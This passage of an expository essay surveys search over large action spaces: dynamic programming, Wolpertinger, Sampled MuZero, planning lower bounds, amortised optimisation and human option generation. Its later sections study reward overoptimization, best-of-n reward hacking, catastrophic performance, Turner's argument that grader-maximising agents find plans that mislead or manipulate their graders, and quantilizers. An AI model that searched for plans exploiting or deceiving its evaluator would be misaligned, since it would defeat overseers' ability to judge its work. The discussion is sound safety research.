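| Row 3 | 3 (3) | 2 (1) | 1 (0) |

The robot works out the numbers in brackets backwards from the exit. From the middle room, going right takes 4 + 1 = 5 minutes and going down takes 2 + 1 = 3, so the robot records 3. At the start, going right takes 1 + 9 = 10 minutes and going down takes 2 + 6 = 8. The best route therefore goes down twice and then right twice. A robot that always entered the quickest next room would start by going right twice and take 11 minutes in total.

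This method is dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. In general, the lowest remaining cost V from a state s is

V(s) = min [cost(s, a) + V(next state)], over the available moves a

An agent that maximises reward uses the same formula, with rewards in place of costs and max in place of min. The knapsack problem's table is another example, with an amount of money in place of the room.

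The small building has only six routes, so the method saves little. A building of 50 by 50 rooms has about 2.5 × 10²⁸ routes but only 2,500 rooms, and the robot has to compare at most two moves in each. Once it knows the best way to finish from a room, it can ignore every route that passes through that room and finishes another way.

The method works because the remaining travel time depends only on where the robot is, not on how it got there. If the robot also slows down as its battery drains, the table needs a separate entry for each combination of room and battery level. With 100 battery levels, the table grows from 2,500 entries to 250,000, and adding ten yes-or-no facts would bring it to 256 million. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. If the time for each move depended on the whole route so far, no two routes could share an entry, and the table would save no work.

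Dynamic programming takes an amount of computation that is polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps, according to *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021). But if the number of states is unlimited and the agent has no other information, it needs about as many simulator trials to choose well as there are possible plans, which is on the order of Aᴴ for A actions and H steps.

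### Looking up the actions nearest to a learned point

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Many agents have a critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state. With a million actions, finding the one with the highest estimate takes a million evaluations per decision.

Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, avoided this by giving each action a position in a continuous space, so that similar actions lie close together. Their program, Wolpertinger, chooses in three steps:

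1. A second network, the actor, takes the current state and outputs a point in the space. The point usually does not match any real action.
2. A lookup finds the k real actions nearest to the point.
3. The critic evaluates these k actions, and the program takes the one with the highest estimate.

An approximate lookup takes time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. During training, the program adjusts the critic to fit the rewards it receives, and adjusts the actor to move its points towards higher critic estimates.

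The third step is useful because a bad action can lie among good ones. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues work out how much it helps in a simplified case. Suppose each nearby action is bad with probability p and then has a value c below the average of the good ones. The values of the good actions are spread evenly from b below that average to b above it. The best of k actions then falls short of the highest possible value by, on average,

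pᵏ(c − b) + [2b / (k + 1)] × [(1 − pᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − p)]

With p = 0.2, b = 1 and c = 5, the shortfall is 2 for one candidate, 0.23 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. The first nine extra candidates therefore reduce the shortfall about nine times as much as the next ninety.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested the program on three kinds of task. In the first, it had to swing up and balance a pole attached to a cart, choosing among a million levels of force. Taking the single nearest action was enough for the program to learn a good policy in about 42 hours. Training was much slower when it considered the 5,000 nearest actions (k = 5,000), because the critic took up nearly all the computing time.

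In the second task, Puddle World, Wolpertinger crossed a grid of 50 by 50 squares while trying to avoid puddles. It could move only right or down and committed to 20 moves at a time, so it had 2²⁰, or about a million, plans to choose from. It found near-optimal plans with k = 1. A version that evaluated every plan was so slow that it did not reach its first test, and the quickest version ran up to 1,250 times as fast. An agent with a map of the puddles could have solved the task exactly by dynamic programming, but Wolpertinger saw only the squares around it and had to learn from rewards.

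The third task was to recommend items to simulated users, using data from a real recommendation system. The program failed to learn when it took only the nearest of the 13,138 items. It did about as well comparing 5 or 10 per cent of the items as comparing them all. Items that lay close together could differ greatly in value, so the critic mattered much more than in Puddle World.

But the program had help finding candidates in this task. When it tried something new during training, it chose from a subset of likely good items that the simulator supplied. Without this help, it typically performed half as well on the larger versions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that a real system would usually have a similar starting point. This is plausible for a shop with years of sales records, but less so for an agent in an unfamiliar setting.

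### Searching over sampled moves

Sampled MuZero, from Hubert and colleagues, also uses a trained network to find candidates, but then looks several moves ahead. It proceeds as follows:

1. When the search reaches a new position, a policy network gives each move a probability π.
2. The program draws K moves from these probabilities, with some added noise at the current position so that unlikely moves sometimes get a chance.
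3. It searches the tree of positions that the drawn moves lead to, and spends more time on moves that look good.
4. It chooses its move with probabilities in proportion to how often the search visited each one, and trains the policy network to give similar probabilities in future.

The search normally uses π to decide which moves deserve attention. If the program draws the moves from π as well, it counts the same preference twice. Suppose π is 0.1 for one move and 0.001 for another. The first then turns up in the draws 100 times as often. If the search also gave it 100 times the weight whenever both turned up, it would favour the first move by roughly 10,000 to 1 on average. Hubert and colleagues correct for this with the weight

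(share of the K draws that landed on the move / probability of drawing it) × π

If the program draws from π itself, the weight is simply the share of the draws.

With this kind of correction, the results approach those of a search over all moves as K grows. The typical error falls in proportion to 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of draws halves it. The error also depends on the policy network. If a full search would favour a move that the network hardly ever proposes, the program needs far more draws to identify that move.

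Go has at most 362 possible moves per turn, counting a pass. Hubert and colleagues trained versions of their program that drew 15, 25, 50 or 100 moves to consider, and the one that drew 50 was nearly as strong as a program that considered every move. They trained each version only once, so small differences between them mean little. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 actions, drawing two was too few for efficient learning, but drawing three worked nearly as well as considering all of them. The program also learned to control a simulated human body by setting 56 separate action values at each step.

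Hubert and colleagues report that Sampled MuZero significantly outperformed other programs at all three difficulty levels of a benchmark that adds delays and noise to simulated robots. It had the best score on ten of the twelve tasks. At the hardest level, another program did slightly better with a four-legged robot, and no program scored above 1.4 with the humanoid, though Sampled MuZero scored 289 on the easy version. Sampling made the search feasible, but it did not solve every task with many actions.

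### When even the list of actions is too long

Wolpertinger needs a table of all the actions to find the nearest ones. This is impossible if an action combines many separate choices, such as how much to order of each product in a warehouse. Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Grid*, replaced the table with sampling. Their method, distance-guided reinforcement learning, chooses an action in three steps:

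1. The actor outputs a point with one coordinate for each of the N components of an action.
2. For each component separately, the program draws a whole number within a distance L of the coordinate, with nearer numbers more likely. It does this K times to get K complete candidates.
3. The critic evaluates the candidates, and the program takes the best one. During training it sometimes takes another, to explore.

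The program trains the actor with a different set of candidates. It adds random noise to the actor's point, rounds the results to get 40 actions, and averages their positions, giving far more weight to those that the critic rates highly. It then moves the actor's output towards this average. The average is less sensitive to a single wrong estimate than the top-rated action is.

An action with 20 components has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, neighbours within a distance of 2. Hoppe and colleagues would draw about 40 of them. Even if L is 1, the actor's point is exactly the best action, and the program draws the right number for each component with probability 0.5, one draw has only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the best action. Hoppe and colleagues accept that so few draws cannot cover the neighbourhood, and rely on training to move the actor's point to a region where good actions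 are common.

Hoppe and colleagues tested the method on mazes, film recommendation, job scheduling and restocking, with up to 10³⁶ actions, and report the median of ten training runs. One comparison method, DNC, searches the neighbourhood by changing one component at a time. In mazes where neighbouring numbers stood for unrelated movements, the new method did up to 66 per cent better than DNC. They give 66 per cent as their largest gain in the abstract, but also report 147 per cent over DNC in film recommendation. In tasks that combined discrete and continuous choices, such as films and their prices, the gain over the best alternative ranged from 11 to 129 per cent.

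In a separate speed test, the new method took about 3 milliseconds per step, whether there were 3,125 actions or 10⁸⁵. DNC's time rose from 13 milliseconds to 80, and Wolpertinger ran out of memory at 10¹⁰ actions. However, the new method needed two to four times as many rounds of training to learn a good policy in the larger mazes and film catalogues as in the smaller ones.

Hoppe and colleagues prove that a training step improves the actor's point if the value changes smoothly with distance. That assumption is reasonable for quantities of stock, since ordering 101 units usually has about the same result as ordering 100. Films have no such order, but the method still got good results with them, so it can work without the assumption, though it isn't guaranteed to.

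Agents built on language models choose from even larger sets. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. The model writes an answer by drawing one token after another from learned probabilities, so the model itself generates the candidates. An agent can draw several complete answers and use another program to rank them. If one answer in fifty is correct, 100 independent draws include a correct one about 87 per cent of the time. For computer code, the ranking program can run tests. For advice or an essay, it often has to be another trained model, which may rank the answers wrongly.

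### What no planner can guarantee

These programs work well on particular tasks, but a designer might want a guarantee that covers every problem of a given kind. Weisz and colleagues studied whether a simple description of value makes such a guarantee possible.

Their planner has a simulator. In each query, it submits a state and an action, and the simulator returns a reward and the next state. The planner also sees d numbers, or features, for each state it meets. For a delivery robot, these might include the number of parcels left and the distance to the depot. The highest total reward that the planner can expect from a state s is an exact weighted sum of its features:

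v*(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θ_dφ_d(s)

Here the φs are the features and the θs are fixed, unknown weights. If the planner could observe v* at d suitable states, it could solve d equations for the weights. But the simulator returns only immediate rewards, and v* depends on the best choices at all later steps, which the planner is trying to find.

An earlier paper, *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020), considered features that give each action's value in the same way. It proved that if the number of actions is exponential in the smaller of d and H, so is the number of queries any planner needs in the worst case. The proof uses a set of problems that differ in which action is special, and a planner that has not yet tried the special action will probably miss it.

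It would be natural to blame the huge number of actions, but Weisz and colleagues showed that far fewer are enough. The number of queries can already grow exponentially when the number of actions is

A ≥ min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2))

and the lower bound on queries is then 2 raised to a multiple of the same minimum. With 100 million features and 10,000 steps, for example, both terms equal 100. If the unknown multiple were 1, a planner facing only 100 actions at each step would need at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, queries. This holds even if each action always leads to the same next state.

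If the number of actions is small and fixed, a planner can do much better. A program called TensorPlan needs a number of queries that grows roughly as a power of

(dH/δ)ᴬ

where δ is the loss of reward that the user will accept. Since A is in the exponent, the guarantee soon becomes useless as actions are added. If dH/δ is 1,000, the expression is a million for two actions and 10³⁰ for ten.

Splitting each choice into yes-or-no questions does not avoid the problem in general. A choice among 1,024 actions would become ten successive choices between two, but the planner would then also need features for the half-finished choices, which the original features do not provide. Because of the lower bound, no general method can construct features that make this work once there are enough actions.

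Other assumptions remove the difficulty. If rewards and transitions are both deterministic and the features give the value of each action, the number of queries need not depend on the number of actions. The number of queries also stays manageable for any number of actions if the features correctly describe the values of both states and actions everywhere, including in states the agent could never reach. Weisz and colleagues doubt that features for a robot could meet this last condition, because the set of positions a robot can reach often has a complicated shape.

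These are worst-case results, so they do not contradict the success of Wolpertinger or Sampled MuZero on particular tasks. But they show that a simple formula for value does not by itself let an agent find good actions. A designer who wants a guarantee must know more about the problem.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Dynamic programming and tree search use the objective when the agent chooses. This is direct optimisation. In amortised optimisation, a designer uses the objective beforehand to train a policy, which later produces an answer without searching. The name comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a purchase over the years in which it uses it. If U(s, a) is the value of option a in situation s, the two can be written as

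direct: a = argmax U(s, a), solved again for each new s

amortised: φ = argmax E[U(s, f(s; φ))], solved once over the training situations; then a = f(s; φ)

Here f is the policy and φ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the agent only has to calculate f, which may take a fraction of a second.

The designer uses the objective to select the policy, but the policy, like a bounded-optimal program, need not evaluate the objective when choosing an action. This matters when the objective changes. Suppose a policy has learned to fund projects B and C from the original list, and project D then rises in value from 4 to 9. The best affordable set is now C and D, worth 20. An agent that searches with the new values will find this set, but a policy that does not take the values as an input will keep funding B and C until someone retrains it. A policy that does take them as an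 input may adapt if its training covered similar changes.

*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, by Marino, Piché and colleagues, describes this inability to adapt as one of three weaknesses of networks that go straight from a situation to an answer. The second is that the answer is usually somewhat worse than the best one the network could have expressed, a difference known as the amortisation gap. The third is that the network gives only one estimate, even if good actions lie in several separate regions.

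Marino and colleagues found that, in a simulated hopping robot, the gap had little effect on performance after training. It did more harm during training, because it kept the robot from trying the best actions and learning from them. Their alternative is a network that starts with a guess and improves it over several steps, using information about how changing the guess would change the estimated value. In one example, it found two separate regions of good actions for a simulated four-legged robot. It also coped with a value estimate other than the one it was trained with. The network has learned how to search, but it still uses the objective, or an estimate of it, when it chooses.

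One objection to the distinction is that most successful systems combine the two methods. Sampled MuZero is a clear case. Its policy network is amortised and its tree search is direct, but the search relies on learned estimates of value, and the results of the search become training data for the policy. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

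where Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, N is the number of visits to the position so far, n(a) is how many of them tried a, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. For a move that the search has not yet tried, the second term is 5 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if the policy gives it 0.001. The search may therefore ignore the second move for a long time, even if it is the best.

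The distinction between direct and amortised still applies to the parts of a system, although the objection shows that it is often a mistake to apply it to the whole. It also helps to predict how the system will fail. If someone gives Sampled MuZero a new objective and corrects its value estimates, its search will use them at once, but it will still choose only among the moves that the old policy proposes. Knowing how a part was trained is not enough to classify it, because a network trained only to give answers might learn to do some form of search internally.

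### Which options come to people's minds

People also choose from sets they could never list. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* distinguishes generating options from trying to list everything one could do, such as standing on one's head, buying seven cans of tomatoes or buying eight. The options people think of have usually already passed some kind of evaluation.

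Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that people use two kinds of value. A cached value is a stored impression of how good something has generally been, such as "steak is good". A context-specific value accounts for the current situation, such as tonight's guest being a vegetarian. Cached values are quick to use but don't reflect the current situation, so people use them to bring a few options to mind, then work out context-specific values for only those few.

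Morris and colleagues first simulated this procedure with an agent that had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in context took 1 unit and performing one took 25. An agent that evaluated every action could act only once, while one that relied on cached values alone could act 41 times. An agent that evaluated five candidates each time could act 34 times, and it usually chose better actions than the agent that relied on cached values alone. When cached and context-specific values were related but not identical, the best number of candidates was between 2 and 12. Choosing the candidates by cached value also worked much better than choosing them at random.

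They then tested whether people behave like this, in nine experiments with 3,972 people. In the first, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had quickly rejected. Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they generally liked each food and how well it suited the restrictions.

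Of the foods that came to mind, 66 per cent were above the midpoint for general liking and 13 per cent were below it. For suitability, the figures were 49 and 33 per cent. But of the foods that people chose, 85 per cent were above the midpoint for suitability and 3 per cent were below it. General liking thus mostly affected which foods people thought of, and suitability mostly affected which of these they chose. In another version, with 105 people, general liking was also a better predictor of which foods came to mind than how often people ate them.

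A weakness of the dinner experiments is that the researchers could not know which foods people had failed to think of. People may simply know more foods they like than foods they dislike. Morris and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with only twelve options, the months of the year. Each month received a random value from 1 to 12 points, and people learned these values by making 132 choices between pairs of months for money. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, for which the best answer is May. The researchers told them that the points from the first stage were irrelevant to this task.

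Months worth more points still came to mind more often. In the first of these experiments, with 324 people, the odds that a 12-point month came to mind were about 1.4 times the odds for a 1-point month. The effect appeared again in two repetitions but was small each time. Once people had thought of a month, its third letter strongly influenced whether they chose it, but its points had no detectable influence.

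A rival explanation is that people remember extreme values more easily, whether good or bad. The worst months did come to mind somewhat more often than months with slightly higher values. To test this explanation, Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,787 people, about half of whom learned values from −1 to −12. Better months came to mind more often overall, but value had no detectable effect among the people who had learned losses. The effects of good values and extreme values may have cancelled out, or it may be that only gains affect what people think of. The evidence for cached value is therefore strongest for things that people have found rewarding.

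Value is probably only part of the explanation. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research from several fields and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. *What Comes to Mind?*, which reports experiments on quantities such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day, also describes a mix of what is likely and what is good. Later experiments by Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips, with over 2,000 people and categories such as zoo animals and vegetables, suggest a more complicated account, according to Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?*

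If Morris and colleagues are right, people combine amortised and direct optimisation roughly as Sampled MuZero does. They use values stored from past experience to generate options, then compare those options by deliberating. This works well when the situation resembles earlier ones. After dental surgery, however, the most suitable dinner may be something a person normally dislikes and so never thinks of.

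## Why more search can lead to worse choices

An agent that has overlooked the most suitable dinner may find it by thinking of more dinners, and adding candidates never lowers the value of the best one. But the agent chooses by its evaluator's estimates, so every extra candidate is also another chance to pick something the evaluator overrates.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent has 1,000 options whose true values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's estimate of each option is its true value plus an error drawn independently from the same distribution. If the agent takes the option with the highest estimate, that estimate averages about 4.6, but the option's true value averages only about 2.3.

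The evaluator's errors average zero across all the options, so the gap comes from the way the agent chooses. An option is more likely to rank first if the evaluator has overrated it, so the winner is usually both good and overrated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the gap when values and errors are independent and normal. If both average zero, then

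expected true value = estimate × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With equal variances, the true value is on average half the estimate. The agent can avoid disappointment by halving every estimate, but this leaves the ranking unchanged, so it still takes the same option.

The correction changes the choice when the evaluator is more accurate about some options than others. Suppose one option has an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 1, and another has an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25. The corrected values are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so the agent should take the second option. To make this correction, the agent has to know how large the evaluator's errors usually are.

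The curse alone is no reason to search less. With ten options instead of 1,000, the agent would overestimate its choice by less, but the true value of that choice would also be lower, at about 1.1.

### When the choice itself gets worse

More search makes the agent's choices worse when the evaluator makes a different kind of error. The table gives the average true value of the option the agent chooses with each of three evaluators. In every case, the true values of ordinary options follow a standard normal distribution.

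| Options considered | Normal errors | Rare, huge errors | Rare, huge errors on harmful options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 | −5.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −10.0 |

The evaluator with rare, huge errors is exactly right about most options, but it overrates one in 1,000 by between a hundred and a million, regardless of the option's true value. A set of ten options includes such an error 1 per cent of the time, and a set of 1,000 includes at least one 63 per cent of the time. When a set includes an error, the agent picks an overrated option, which is worth 0 on average. With 10,000 options an error is almost certain, so the agent does no better than choosing at random.

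This is a simple case of heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme far more often than normally distributed errors. When errors are normally distributed, a very high estimate usually combines a high value with a moderately large error, but when errors have much heavier tails than values, it usually comes from an enormous error alone and gives almost no information about value.

In the last column, the overrated options are also harmful, with a true value of −10. An evaluator that learned from ordinary options can easily make this kind of error when it has to judge unusual ones. The agent rarely finds one of these harmful options in a short search but almost always finds one in a long search.

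Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can never produce such a decline. An evaluator can also be badly wrong without doing harm. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an evaluator adds the same constant to every true value. It still ranks the options correctly, so more search cannot make the choice worse. The safe amount of search therefore depends on which options the evaluator overrates, and its average accuracy may reveal little about this.

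### Exact search in machine translation

Researchers can seldom find the option that an evaluator rates highest, because there are too many options to check. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found it for a neural translation program in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. The program built a German sentence one token at a time and gave each possible next token a probability. A translation's score was the product of its tokens' probabilities.

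Translation programs usually relied on beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial translations at each step and extends only those. Stahlberg and Byrne made the search exact by using the fact that each added token multiplies the score by a number below 1, so a translation's score can only fall as it grows. Their method has three steps:

1. Run beam search and record the score of the complete translation it finds.
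2. Extend partial translations one token at a time, and abandon any whose score falls below the best complete score so far. Every translation that begins in the same way would score lower still.
3. Whenever a better complete translation turns up, use its score as the new limit, and continue until nothing remains to extend.

The experiment used 2,169 English sentences and measured translation quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches a human translation. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step.

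| Search method | BLEU | Missed the highest-scoring translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the highest-scoring translation contained no words. For example, if a good translation has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.7, its score is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation needs only the end-of-sentence marker, so it scores higher if the program gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the start. This happened more often with longer sentences, including almost all those of more than 40 tokens.

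Ruling out empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many of the highest-scoring translations were still less than half as long as the original. They then applied a common remedy, dividing the logarithm of each score by the translation's length. On the shorter sentences where they could test this, exact search now reached a BLEU score of 36.4, still below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search had reached without the remedy.

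Translation quality began to fall well before the search was exact. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that quality peaked with a beam of 10 and fell with larger beams as the translations became too short. These programs are now old, but the exact-search experiment is still unusually clear evidence because it separates the search from the evaluator. The search worked perfectly, and the program had given useful translations only because its usual search missed the ones the program rated highest.

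### Picking the best of n answers

An agent built on a language model can draw n answers and take the one that a second model, the reward model, rates highest. Gao and colleagues measured how well this best-of-n method performs as n grows. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to stand in for the objective. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as evaluators.

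The amount of search can be expressed as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that Ortega and colleagues used to charge an agent for departing from its prior. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of this number, the gain in true value was close to

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the evaluator. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls after that. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 with about 150 answers and is down to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000 and found that its predictions held.

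Larger evaluators and more training data both raised the true score the search could reach. Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search, but its true score peaked after about the same amount of search.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions the true value changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem allows all four patterns. Because there is at most one turning point, a designer can find the best n by a simple search, provided some answers have both true and estimated scores.

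Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why too much search and too little both cost something. They compare best-of-n with a good policy that the designer would like to match. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most about

C/n + ε√n

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε is the evaluator's typical error on the language model's own answers. C is roughly how many times more likely the good policy is than the language model to give the answers it typically gives. The first term is the cost of not drawing a good enough answer. The second is the cost of drawing answers that the evaluator overrates.

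With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms add up to 0.2 for 100 answers and to about 1 for 10,000. The shortfall can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at 10,000 answers. The bound is only an upper limit, and many evaluators will do better. But Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the shortfall does grow with √n.

Their alternative separates the amount of computation from the trust placed in the evaluator. It chooses each answer with a probability equal to

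the language model's own probability × max(0, (estimate − λ)/β)

where β is a number the user sets, a separate quantity from Gao's β, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. More computation only makes the method follow this distribution more closely. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n became less accurate once n was large, while the new method did not. Users still have to choose β, and the best choice depends on C and ε, which they may not know.

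Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much search a given amount of training data can support. In their model, true values are normal with standard deviation σ, and the evaluator learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the gain is at most about

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

where p is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds log(pM), further search cannot raise this limit, because the data do not contain enough information to pick out better answers.

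They tested the effect of M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the objective and evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest true value that best-of-n reached closely followed √(log M). For the smallest evaluator, this formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation, but growth in proportion to log M accounted for 99.0 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the gains slow down than that they follow this exact formula. By the formula, 500 times as much data raises the gain by only about 40 per cent.

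### When a capable search does worse than none

A choice can fall short of the best and still be much better than doing nothing. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) therefore measure harm from a baseline, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that breaks a vase does worse than the baseline, but nobody would call that a catastrophe. To measure how bad a result is, they also use a second, usually much lower value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. If the baseline is 100 and the second value is 0, an agent that achieves 20 has undone 80 per cent of the benefits that people already had.

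In a companion paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine when maximising a faulty evaluator leads to catastrophe. Only a competent robot can do great damage, as their comparison of two robots illustrates. One has an untrained control program, so it falls over and lies there. The other is extremely capable and maximises an arbitrary reward, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

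They prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences an evaluator must contain if a perfect maximiser is to stay above a safety threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and the result of pursuing an arbitrary reward. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach most of the safe outcomes, so the evaluator has to identify many of them.

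If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary reward leads to about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The evaluator then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, if p is one in a million, and about 290 gigabytes if p is one in a trillion. So whether the requirement is prohibitive depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues expect them to be extreme, since describing a single outcome in full could take terabytes.

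The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because people who dislike one blackout will dislike most blackouts. A second theorem allows whole groups of similar outcomes to share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that 1/p could stay just as large, but their argument assumes that an agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none. That seems too pessimistic for a broad group such as "the lights stay on", because an agent could usually reach at least one outcome in it.

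They also prove that a limited search can improve on an uninformed policy, even when the evaluator has very little information, if the evaluator is well designed and the agent stays close enough to that policy. The theorem shows that a suitable amount of search exists, but a designer still has to find it.

### Turner's argument against maximising a grader's output

Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents to maximise an evaluator's output at all. He called the evaluator a grader. His example is an AI that should make diamonds and looks for the plan with the highest predicted number of diamonds. The argument can be set out as follows:

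1. The agent searches all possible plans for the one with the highest grade.
2. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length, so they include many that would mislead the grader. If people do the grading, for example, some plans would manipulate them.
3. Nobody can build a grader that judges every one of these plans correctly.
4. The plan with the highest grade will therefore probably be one that misleads the grader.
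5. Designers should therefore not make agents pursue high grades.

Turner illustrated the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard. A child who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work gains by deceiving her. If he cares about working hard instead, he may grade a few plans in his head, but he does not search for the plan he would grade highest. Turner did not object to using grades during training to shape what an agent cares about.

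The fourth claim follows from the third if the misleading plans receive higher grades than any good plan, as the harmful options did in the table above. Otherwise, a grader with small errors may still give its highest grade to a good plan. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that no trained grader would be secure against an agent as capable as the ones he had in mind. He accepted that a grader could safely approve one fixed plan and reject all others, but the designer would already have to know that plan. His claim is about plans that people could not have specified themselves.

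Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that this was an important risk but denied that the alternative avoided it. Giving a child values can also go wrong. A child who learns to value challenging work might keep enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. An AI that learns to value pretty, transparent stones might fill the world with quartz. Shah thought that Turner had examined errors in graders but had not examined errors in values in the same way. He added that a grader only has to be good enough that the agent cannot find its mistakes.

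Turner answered that an agent with slightly wrong values makes mistakes but does not search for them, whereas an agent that wants high grades does. Shah doubted that the difference was that clear. Suppose an AI that values diamonds finds a cheaper way to make them that leaves some impurities. It must decide how impure a diamond can be, and its search for efficiency will keep leading it to borderline cases. Shah's reply seems right about agents that optimise hard. Turner's distinction matters more for agents that consider few plans and stop when they suspect an error.

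Wei Dai objected that an agent that considers only some plans still picks the one it rates highest. People consider few plans, yet some invent destructive ideologies while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. He also worried that an agent that gave up maximisation would lose to competitors that kept maximising. Turner replied that exhaustive maximisation wastes effort, because the agent has to protect its grader against its own search. Another critic thought planning might be too useful to abandon, in which case researchers would have to learn to make it safe.

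An agent that considers only three plans can still be unsafe, as Shah pointed out, because the danger depends on where the plans came from. If a strong search has already selected those three for high grades, choosing among them is much like choosing among millions.

### Whether the objective or the procedure is at fault

Turner's argument still judges plans by the objective. A plan that fools the grader is bad because it produces few diamonds. But the argument shows that an agent that wants diamonds may get more of them if it does not maximise its own estimates over every plan. One participant in the debate argued that the agent could work this out for itself. If it asked what would happen if it chose plans by exhaustive search, it would predict that it would end up with a misleading plan, so it would have a reason to choose differently. The utilitarians' reply has the same form, but it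 concerns the time and effort of calculating rather than errors of estimation.

But the argument does count against defining the right plan as whichever one a panel of experts would rate highest. Under that definition, a plan that manipulates the experts into giving it the highest rating is correct, and nobody can call it a failure without appealing to another standard. Turner accepted that a function that rates every plan correctly might exist in principle, but he objected that the panel's ratings are not such a function, even if the experts are wise and think for a long time.

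### Quantilizers

An agent with a faulty evaluator can limit the damage by not always taking the top option. One suggestion in the debate over Turner's argument was to choose at random, with options of higher estimated value being more likely, as in the formula from Ortega and colleagues. This helps with small errors, but if the evaluator hugely overrates one option, the formula gives that option nearly all the probability.

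In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a method that limits the probability of choosing any option, however high its estimate. It uses a base distribution B that the designer trusts, such as the probability that a careful person would choose each option. The quantilizer ranks the options by their estimates, keeps the top ones until they make up a fraction q of the base probability, and chooses among these at random in proportion to B. If q is 0.01, it in effect draws at random from the best-looking 1 per cent of what the careful person might do.

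The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Options outside the top fraction have probability zero. Those inside it become 1/q times as likely as before, so for every option a,

P(a) ≤ B(a)/q

If h(a) is the harm an option does, and harm is never negative, then multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up gives

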